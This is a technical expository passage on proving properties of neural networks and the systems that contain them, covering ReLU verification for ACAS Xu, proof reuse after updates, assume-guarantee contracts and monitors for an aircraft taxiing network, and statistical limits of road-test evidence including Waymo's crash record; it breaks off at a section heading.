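Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. There is a separate network for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which is set to one of nine values.

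Each network has about 13,000 weights and 300 hidden neurons in six layers. Every hidden neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which takes an input z and outputs max(0, z), replacing negative numbers with zero.

Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which still leaves gaps between the tested points. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten exact properties, including these two:

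- If the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away (about 17 kilometres) and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself is flying at 1,145 or more, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.
- If the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching nearly head-on, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more (980 for the aircraft itself), "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score.

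Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks the property was meant to cover, in about 11 minutes each on average. It proved the distant-intruder property for 41 networks, in an average of 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on the other four.

How useful a proof is depends on which property it establishes. At the speeds in the head-on property, the gap between the aircraft closes in less than a second, so the proof does not show that the network warns early enough. Katz and colleagues also did not prove that following the advisories avoids collisions. Proving that would require a model of how the aircraft move.

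The specification can also be wrong. One property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks, but these later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. Checking another property exposed a real fault, an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table, and the plan was to retrain that network. In both cases the solver showed only that the network and the specification conflicted, and people had to decide which to change.

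### Covering infinitely many inputs

A solver can cover the infinitely many inputs in even a small range of distances and speeds because a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. Once the solver fixes which neurons are on (with a positive input) and which are off, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Linear programming can then determine whether any input in the range violates the property. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a solver has to discard nearly all of them without examining them one by one.

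It does this by bounding and branching, which a network with two neurons can illustrate:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − w ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between 0 and 1.

Let w be 1, and let the specification be that f(x) never exceeds 0.5.

The solver first computes the range of each neuron's input. The first neuron's input is never negative, so the solver can treat that neuron as on. The second neuron's input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so it could be on or off. The first neuron outputs at most 1 and the second at least 0, which gives f(x) ≤ 1. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the specification. It is weak because the solver bounds each neuron separately, even though x can't be 1 for one neuron and below 0.5 for the other.

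The solver therefore branches on the second neuron:

- If it is off, x is at most 0.5 and f(x) = x, which is at most 0.5.
- If it is on, x is at least 0.5 and f(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The specification holds in both cases, so it holds for every x.

A better bound can make the branching unnecessary. For any number a between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least az. Using a = 1 for the second neuron gives f(x) ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 in one step. Leading verifiers now search for good values of a across a whole network and branch only where the bounds are still too weak.

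Reluplex also tries to avoid branching. It lets its trial values temporarily break the ReLU rule for some neurons, tries to repair them, and branches on a neuron only after five repairs. Each branch narrows the ranges of other neurons. Katz and colleagues found that the solver often had to branch on only about 10% of the neurons and could settle the rest from their ranges. The proofs of the head-on property took an average of 1,240 branchings per network.

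Proof time depends heavily on the size of the input region. Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex to rule out adversarial examples near five chosen inputs to one network. For one of these inputs, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in the input values would alter the advisory. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours.

### Worst cases and typical cases

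Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input to a network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network once, but finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT, a logic problem that requires making at least one of the three conditions in every clause true.

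The proof builds a network that encodes the puzzle. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one neuron is enough to test a clause:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

This is 1 if any of the three conditions is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A few more neurons rule out inputs that aren't close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known method does.

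This is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that verifying a typical trained network takes exponential time, or that any particular proof is infeasible. Even networks built from 3-SAT puzzles are not always hard to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 such networks, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved all of them.

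How hard a network is to verify also depends on more than its size and behaviour. Another benchmark in the competition came from a program that rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes.

### A proof lost to a small weight change

A proof about a network applies only to the weights it was made for. Suppose that retraining changes w in the two-neuron example from 1 to 0.9. Nothing changes while the second neuron is off. When it is on,

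f(x) = x − 0.9(x − 0.5) = 0.1x + 0.45,

which rises to 0.55 at x = 1. The proved limit of 0.5 is now false for every x above 0.5.

For any w between 0 and 1, the maximum is 1 − 0.5w:

| w | Maximum of f | Limit of 0.5 | Limit of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | holds | holds |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | fails | holds |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | fails | holds |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | fails | fails |

A limit of 0.6 holds for every w from 0.8 to 1. The maximum is 0.5 at w = 1 and rises by 0.5 for each unit that w falls, so w can fall by (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2 before the limit fails. A limit of 0.5 fails as soon as w falls at all. An engineer who expects to update a network can therefore benefit from proving a slightly looser property, which may still hold after a small update.

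In a real network, thousands of weights may change at once, and their effects can add up, as the effects of tiny changes to many pixels in an image can. A tolerance that covers every combination of changes is likely to be much smaller than the tolerance for one weight.

### Reusing the old proof

When an update exceeds the known tolerance, the engineer needs a new proof but may be able to reuse part of the old one. Incremental verification keeps the old proof's branching and recalculates the bounds with the new weights, so it does not rely on the old conclusion. In the example with w = 0.9, the solver would skip the first, inconclusive bound and go directly to the two cases. It would confirm the limit of 0.6, and for the limit of 0.5 it would find the violation at x = 1.

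*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the proof for a network when verifying an updated version. In the paper's example, a network of four ReLUs is updated, and verifying the new version from scratch took four branchings and nine bound calculations, four of them for cases that the solver then had to split. Starting from the five final cases of the old proof took only five calculations. IVAN also drops branchings that helped little in the old proof, which reduced the number of calculations to three.

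On average, IVAN was 3.8 times as fast as verifying the updated network from scratch for ACAS Xu networks, and 2.4 times as fast for image classifiers. The largest speed-up was 43-fold. Ugare and colleagues also proved that if the weights change by less than a certain bound, verifying the old and new networks requires exactly the same branching. Beyond that bound, they found that the branching was similar after practical updates such as rounding the weights to fewer digits. IVAN requires the old and new networks to have the same layout of neurons, because the stored branching refers to individual ReLUs.

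Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, reported speed-ups of up to 100-fold in verifying networks that keep adapting while in use. Their method first checks whether the margin from an earlier proof is large enough to absorb the change. If so, it needs no new bounds. Otherwise, it can still reuse the results for layers before the first changed one. Fine-tuning only the last layer therefore leaves most of the old calculation valid. This is one of the few cases where an engineer can treat part of a network as an unchanged module.

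Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the Reluplex method to updated networks. When the property held both before and after the update, their solver was sometimes several orders of magnitude faster than starting again. In some other cases it was slower, and in all of these the researchers found evidence that a small change to the weights had essentially changed the network's behaviour.

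### What verifiers could handle in 2026

For networks the size of ACAS Xu, better solvers have made reuse less important. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a time limit of 116 seconds for each combination. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on its successful proofs of the distant-intruder property, more than 80 times that limit, though it ran on older hardware.

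The main track of the competition contained 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Network | Weights | Property | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Flight stays stable within a region | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewordings stay in the same class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
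| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties of Katz and colleagues | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid predictors | 4,000 to 680,000 | Limits on power and voltage hold within a tolerance | 68 of 69 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 keeps the class | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing between one pixel and all of them keeps the class | 18 of 18 |

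The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle it. VGGNet16 is almost 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet the winning verifier solved every VGGNet16 problem. The attention mechanism in a transformer multiplies activations together, and these products are harder to bound than a ReLU. The vision transformers had only two or three layers and classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

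The overall success rate of 94% is a poor guide to networks in general. Nearly a third of the problems came from the tiny sentence classifiers, and the people who proposed the benchmarks often removed problems that were too easy. On a set of 60 image problems, many chosen for their difficulty, the winner solved 38.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. Reluplex could not fully guarantee its proofs, because it rounded numbers to save time. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a report that no counterexample exists is harder to check. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. No other tool refuted any of them, but the benchmark's designers had already removed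 problems with known counterexamples, so false proofs would have been hard to detect. ACT also received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

### Language models and the missing specification

Verifying a language model is harder, partly because of its size and its attention layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to verify GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. The method checks whether the model's choice of next token would stay the same if the numbers representing the input changed very slightly. With changes of up to 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples. These certificates are not strict proofs, because the method relies on a safety multiplier that the researchers set by experiment. With a multiplier of 1.5, the method had certified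 54%, but the researchers raised the multiplier to 2.0 to eliminate wrong certificates.

Such a tiny region probably contains no other real text. The competition's tests of sentence classifiers come closer to covering real rewordings. The designers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning and used a language model to convert each one to 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all the results. The property to prove was that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The winner found that this held for 418 boxes and failed for 662. But the proofs cover only the small classifier, and a new rewording could fall outside the box.

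Even a much faster verifier would need a precisely stated property to prove. ACAS Xu has five inputs with physical units, five possible answers and a lookup table to compare those answers with. A chatbot's developers might want to prove that it never flatters a user, but nobody knows how to write an inequality over its output scores that separates flattery from deserved praise. The set of inputs is just as hard to define. People understand the category "every message from someone in distress", but nobody knows how to specify it in terms of the numbers that enter the network.

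Engineers can specify some narrow behaviours exactly, such as never producing a particular word. OpenAI could have written such a rule about goblins, but only after someone noticed the habit. The missing specification that Kuwajima and colleagues described is therefore a separate obstacle from NP-completeness, and faster solvers won't remove it.

### Proofs about ordinary code

Some useful properties of ordinary software are easy to specify. For example, an engineer can state that a program should not read or write memory outside the space it was given, without describing everything the program is for. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic described a project in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

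Such work used to take experts years. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. The new proofs establish narrower properties than overall correctness. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

A separate program checks every step, so people can accept these results without trusting Claude's reasoning. A language model can therefore help produce strong guarantees about other software even though nobody can give a comparable guarantee about the model itself. People still have to confirm that the stated property is the one they want.

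Proofs about code are also easier to maintain than proofs about neural networks. Ugare and colleagues point out that a change to a program often affects only a small part of it, so a verifier can keep most of the old proof. But most updates to a neural network change weights throughout one or more layers, so the solver may have to recalculate the bounds in every case of the old proof, even when the network's behaviour has barely changed.

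## Verifying an aircraft taxiing system that contains a network

Engineers can use an assume-guarantee contract to avoid redoing a proof about a network after every update. The contract covers the network's output, so they don't have to analyze its internals. They work out what the rest of the system needs from that output and prove that the whole system is safe whenever the output meets those needs. They then only have to check whether the network's output does meet them.

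In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses camera images of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

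### The assume-guarantee rule

Call the controller and aircraft M₁, the camera and network M₂, and the two safety limits P. The contract is an assumption, A, about how the estimates relate to the aircraft's true position. The rule is:

- if M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds,
- and M₂ always satisfies A,
- then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

The condition on M₁ does not involve the network, so engineers can check it with a model checker, a program that explores every state of a finite model. The condition on M₂ does not involve the controller. A is therefore all that one side may assume about the other, which makes it an interface in Parnas's sense.

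The difficulty is finding a suitable A. In an earlier proposal, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu started from the network. They looked for input regions where it always gave the same answer, and proved this with a network solver. They found 177 regions in ACAS Xu where the network was safe from some or all kinds of wrong answer, but left open how to connect such facts precisely to the safety of a whole system. The 2023 study instead derives A from the controller and aircraft.

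### Computing the weakest assumption

The study computes the weakest possible A, which rules out only the estimates that could lead to an accident. A stricter version would reject networks that are good enough.

In the simplest version of the model, the aircraft is left of centre, central or right of centre, and it is heading left, straight or right. The calculation has four steps:

1. Check that the system is safe when every estimate is correct. This exposes faults in the controller itself.
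2. Let the estimates take any value, however wrong, and find every way the aircraft can break a limit.
3. Work backwards from those failures to the last estimate that could have prevented each one.
4. Forbid the estimates that lead to failure and allow all the others.

The table shows the result for an aircraft that is central or right of centre. The left side is a mirror image.

| True state | Safe commands |
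|---|---|
| Central, heading straight | Left, straight or right |
| Central, heading right | Left or straight |
| Right of centre, heading straight | Left or straight |
| Right of centre, heading right | Left only |

In the last case, three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left: "right of centre, heading right", "right of centre, heading straight" and "central, heading right". A allows all three, although two are wrong.

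None of these steps uses the network's weights, so the size of the network doesn't matter. With 101 positions instead of three, M₁ had 92,709 states, and computing the assumption took 82 seconds on a laptop.

### Monitoring the estimates

The system doesn't know the aircraft's true position during operation, so Păsăreanu and colleagues computed a second version of A that refers only to the sequence of the network's estimates. A run-time monitor can check this version and stop the aircraft as soon as an estimate violates it. A model checker confirmed that the system with the monitor never exceeds either limit.

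The monitor can check the estimates without access to the true values because, in the model, the aircraft starts from a known position and each command has exactly one result. The estimates determine the commands, which determine where the aircraft must be, so the monitor is in effect doing dead reckoning. Its size fits this explanation. At all seven resolutions tested, it had two fewer states than there are combinations of position and heading, and in the simplest version two combinations can never occur.

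The guarantee therefore depends on the real aircraft responding exactly as the model predicts. If a gust of wind or a wet surface made the aircraft drift off course, the monitor could accept a dangerous estimate. Engineers could include such disturbances in the model, but the monitor would then have to reject more estimates.

### Measuring how often the assumption fails

The same researchers estimated how likely failures are in a companion study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023). They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and replaced the camera and network with a table of error rates. The network recognised a heading to the left 95.7% of the time but a heading to the right only 51.6% of the time. A probabilistic model checker can combine such rates with the model of the controller and aircraft to calculate the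 chance of an accident within a given number of steps.

At the error rates published for the three-position model, the second estimate would break A in about 8% of runs that start with the aircraft central and heading straight. The network often mistakes this heading for a left one, so the controller turns right 29.4% of the time. The aircraft is then right of centre and heading right, where only a left turn is safe, and the next estimate fails to produce one 25.7% of the time. Both errors occur in 0.294 × 0.257, or 7.6%, of runs. The mirror-image route adds only 0.1%, because the network is much better at recognising a heading to the left. Like the published model, this calculation treats errors in position and heading as independent.

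With the monitor, those runs end in a stop instead of an accident. The chance of a stop approaches 100% as the journey gets longer, so a system can meet its safety limits by stopping and still be useless for taxiing. With a more accurate network, that chance grows much more slowly.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that rejects an image when neurons in TaxiNet's later layers show a pattern associated with large errors. It accepted 82.1% of the images. On those, accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position, and the calculated risk of an accident fell. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it stops trying after a set number of rejections in a row. The calculated chance of reaching that limit is very small, but the calculation assumes that each picture's chance of rejection is independent of earlier results, whereas in fog one rejection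 would probably be followed by another.

### Why the perception half resists proof

To prove that M₂ always satisfies A, engineers would need to define every image the camera could produce at each position, in any light or weather, and nobody knows how to do that. A network solver can prove that small changes to the pixels of one photograph don't matter, but snow on the centre line changes the pixels too much for such a proof to cover. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check of this condition infeasible.

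Measured error rates are a weaker substitute. They apply only if the test images are representative and conditions stay the same. A network whose weights never change can therefore begin to violate A when the weather changes. Researchers often leave such assumptions unstated. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of assumptions behind guarantees for physical systems under computer control, found that many analyses rely on accurate sensing without stating that assumption.

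A related difficulty with monitors is that someone has to define the condition to watch for. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes defining conditions in terms of a network's internal representation of what it sees. For example, one condition is that a robot's gripper must not drop an object before reaching the deposit box. This helps where no simple measurement exists, but the monitor then also relies on a learned representation.

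Engineers can reduce how much depends on the network. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a network, has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings.

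Suppose the car ahead is 20 metres away, the radar reads 19.8 and the laser reads 20.3. The median is 20.3 if the camera reads 500 and 19.8 if it reads zero. Whenever two of the three readings are within the permitted error, so is the median. When the radar and laser are both within that error, the distance is therefore accurate whatever the network outputs, even after retraining. Testing is needed only for other conditions.

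ScenicProver combines proofs, tests and stated assumptions into a single probability. If the distance contract holds in at least 99.5% of cases and the braking contract in at least 99%, both hold in at least 98.5%, even if they never fail in the same case. When engineers update one component, they need to recheck only that component's contract. With the same amount of computing, Vin and colleagues obtained stronger guarantees this way than by testing the whole system at once. They ran their tests in simulation and left the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

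### Better average accuracy is not a contract

A developer might assume that a more accurate network will meet any contract that the old one met. The taxiing system shows why this is wrong. Suppose that an old and a new network each process 1,000 images of an aircraft that is right of centre and heading right:

| | Correct estimates | Wrong but harmless | Wrong and dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network | 0 | 1,000 ("central, heading right") | 0 |
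| New network | 950 | 0 | 50 ("central, heading straight") |

With the old network, the controller always turns left and the aircraft stays safe, even though the network's output is never correct. The new network is correct 95% of the time but violates the contract 50 times.

Retraining the rest of the system doesn't always help. Wu and colleagues, whose stereo-camera experiment showed better disparity estimates leading to worse car detection, call an improvement self-defeating if a downstream model gets worse even after retraining. They divide the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts:

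- *Upstream error* is what would remain even with the best conceivable downstream model, because the upstream output lacks information that the task needs.
- Approximation error arises because the downstream model is of a limited kind, such as one that can only draw a straight line between two classes.
- *Estimation error* arises because the downstream model learns from a limited number of examples.

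Improving the upstream model can increase any of these. For example, suppose a network estimates parcel weights, and a downstream rule should accept 2 kg parcels and reject those of 1 kg and 3 kg. The rule can use only one cut-off.

| | 1 kg parcel | 2 kg parcel | 3 kg parcel | Average error | Mistakes with the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old network's estimate | 1 kg | 2 kg | 1.4 kg | 0.53 kg | 0 of 3 |
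| New network's estimate | 1 kg | 2 kg | 3 kg | 0 | 1 of 3 |

Accepting everything above 1.7 kg works perfectly with the old network, but no single cut-off works with the new one. The new estimates contain all the necessary information, so the upstream error is zero, but the approximation error has risen from zero to one-third. As in a correction cascade, the downstream part had come to depend on a mistake. A rule with two cut-offs would fix the problem.

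In the stereo-camera experiment, Wu and colleagues attributed the loss in car detection to upstream error, because the new model was less accurate at long range. The system calculates distance as a constant divided by disparity, so the same error in disparity causes a much larger error in distance when the object is far away. If the constant is 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40, and reading it as 39 gives a distance of 10.3 metres. An object 50 metres away has a disparity of 8, and reading it as 7 gives 57 metres. The disparity test treats these mistakes as equal, although the first changes the distance by 0.3 metres and the second by 7. A useful contract for this system would limit the error in distance at each range instead of the average error in disparity.

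When a system has two upstream models, Wu and colleagues also distinguish a compatibility error, because the best version of one model depends on the other's mistakes. Separate contracts for the two models would not account for this error unless they also covered how the models' errors relate.

### Connecting network solvers to theorem provers

Engineers can prove both halves of the rule when the network reads a few numbers instead of images. They usually need a network solver for the half about the network and a theorem prover, which checks every step of a proof that people write, for the half about movement over time. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) presents Vehicle, a language that connects the two tools. An engineer writes the contract once, and Vehicle translates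 it for a network solver and for any of four theorem provers.

In their main example, a network steers a car against a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. Let p₀ and p₁ be the car's previous and current positions, measured from the middle of the road, and r₀ and r₁ the sensor's readings of them. The contract is that whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the middle, the network's change to the car's sideways velocity, N, satisfies

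|N + 2r₁ − r₀| < 1.25.

It is possible to check by hand that this is enough. In the last step, velocity and wind together moved the car by p₁ − p₀. In the next step they move it by the same amount plus N and any change in the wind, d:

p₂ = p₁ + (p₁ − p₀) + N + d.

Write N as r₀ − 2r₁ + c, where the contract keeps c between −1.25 and 1.25. Each reading is the true position plus a sensor error, e₀ or e₁. The positions then cancel, leaving

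p₂ = e₀ − 2e₁ + c + d.

The size of p₂ is therefore less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3. The next reading must be within 3.25, so the contract applies again, and the same argument holds for every later step. A car that starts at rest in the middle of the road, in still air, always stays less than 3 units from the middle.

The argument uses nothing about the network except the contract. If the last two readings were 0.5 and 1, N could be anything between −2.75 and −0.25, so very different networks could satisfy the contract. After retraining, an engineer would rerun the solver on the new network and keep the rest of the proof. The perception problem remains, because the proof assumes that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25, and neither tool can prove this.

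Daggitt and colleagues also verified a small network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Its contract requires the drug already in the patient's blood plus the peak from the new dose to stay below a safe limit. A proof of about 1,200 lines shows that any network meeting this contract keeps the concentration safe indefinitely. The proof uses a simplified model that treats the body as a single compartment.

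The theorem prover accepts the solver's result without checking it, so an error in that result would undermine the whole proof. The researchers expect solvers to eventually produce proofs that the theorem prover can check.

### Which changes leave the system proof standing

The proof about the rest of the system survives any change to the network that still meets the contract, even if every weight is different. Whether the network still meets the contract is a separate question, which engineers have to answer again after each change. For the taxiing system, the work divides as follows:

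| Change | Proof about controller and aircraft | What engineers must recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Still valid | Whether the new estimates satisfy A |
| New camera, same network | Still valid | Whether the estimates from its images satisfy A |
| Unfamiliar weather | Valid if the aircraft still moves as modelled | Error rates in that weather |
| New controller | No longer applies | A itself, then the network against the new A |
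| Narrower taxiway | No longer applies | A itself, then the network against the new A |

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want to extend this approach to vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models. The large model would pass its conclusions to the rest of the system through an interface with a contract. A monitor would check the contract's assumptions, and a simple verified controller would take over if any of them failed. They don't try to verify the large model itself. If an updated model met the same contracts and interface requirements, engineers might not have to verify the whole system again.

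The paper is a research agenda and reports no tests of a complete system. It also acknowledges that the interface can misdescribe the scene. If the vision model leaves out a pedestrian, the planner may reason correctly from the description and still cause a collision. The fallback controller can prevent this only if it gets information about the pedestrian from another source.

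## Waymo's driving record and evidence that spans many software versions

Engineers who can't prove that a network meets its contract have to run it on a sample of inputs and estimate how often it fails. This applies to the taxiing system's camera network, chatbots and driverless cars. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published crash figures for more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Its cars drove those miles on many versions of the software, so it is unclear how well the figures apply to the version now on the road.

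### The rule of three

Testing every input is usually impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible 100-token prompts. If a billion computers had each checked a billion prompts a second since the universe began, they would have checked about 4 × 10³⁵ of them.

A tester who only wants to know how often a system fails in ordinary use doesn't need to cover them all. Suppose that the system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

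(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n,

because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean run of n trials would happen less than 5% of the time. This is the rule of three: n trials without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula, so 3,000 clean trials give a bound of one in 1,000 for a chatbot just as they would for a thermostat.

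The rule holds only if the trials are independent and come from the same mix of inputs as real use, the tester recognises every failure, and the system stays the same throughout. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that assuming independence leads to cautious claims only in some cases. The rule also gives no protection against someone who searches for inputs that cause failures.

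### How many miles rare failures require

Deaths on the road are rare per mile, so bounding their rate takes an enormous number of miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, started from the US rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a developer would need

n ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

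without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. The requirement grows if the cars do have failures, or if the developer wants to show that they are better than people.

| Miles needed, by human rate per 100 million miles | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To bound the rate at the human level, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
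| To estimate a rate of that size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

Aviation sets much stricter targets. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion hours would require three billion hours without a failure, or about 34 years of continuous testing with 10,000 copies of the system. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, which is about one failure in ten billion hours. With 10,000 copies running, the first failure would take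 114 years on average to appear, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish such rates, whatever the software's internal design.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. That is almost the RAND figure, but Waymo accumulated the miles by operating a taxi service, after it had decided that the cars were safe enough to release.

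| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The first row corresponds to about 183 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault and injuries to people outside the Waymo car. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if its driving may have contributed, because police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that made no contact.

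The benchmark covers all human driving of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties, including driving by drunk and distracted people. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the areas where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It does not adjust for time of day because the data on human mileage are not detailed enough.

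Waymo also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, that figure would fall to about 2.6 and the reduction to about 74%. The airbag figures have no such correction and still show an 82% reduction, so the result does not depend on the correction.

Other comparisons have found similar results. In an insurance study led by Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for vehicles in general and 90% lower than those for recent models. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did its own analysis and reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles.

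The reduction in injury crashes varies by city and type of crash. Injury crashes were 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%.

Waymo states that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of death rates. Even if nobody had died in 271 million miles, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The national rate includes freeways and rural roads, so it is not a close match for city taxis.

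### How much of the record belongs to the current version

The 271 million miles span many software releases. Waymo pools them because splitting the miles by release would leave too few in each group, and it points out that studies of automatic emergency braking often pool several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for Waymo's purpose, which is to measure how its service has affected road safety so far. Waymo treats the safety of a new release as a separate question and evaluates each candidate against acceptance criteria before using it.

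Suppose only a tenth of the miles count as evidence about the version now driving. If those 27 million miles were free of deaths, they would put an upper bound on its death rate of 3/27 million, or about 11 per 100 million miles, which is ten times the human rate. The current version could be much safer than human drivers, but this mileage alone couldn't establish that.

A tenth of Waymo's record, or 27 million miles, would be more than enough to compare injury crash rates. Human drivers would have about 102 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo, at its overall rate, would have about 18, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Combining miles from different software versions therefore matters most for the rarest and worst outcomes, where even the full record is barely long enough for a comparison.

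Pooling can also hide a change for the worse. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes and the updated cars had driven 5% of all the miles, the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles, and the reported reduction would fall from 82% to 81%. Someone who looked at the updated cars separately would probably notice, because those cars would have had about 18 injury crashes instead of nine.

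The strictest response is to start collecting evidence again after every update. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software, and each version needs at least some testing on the road. It also acknowledges that frequent updates may make this infeasible. Developers therefore look for ways to reuse some of the old evidence.

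### Replaying old situations in simulation

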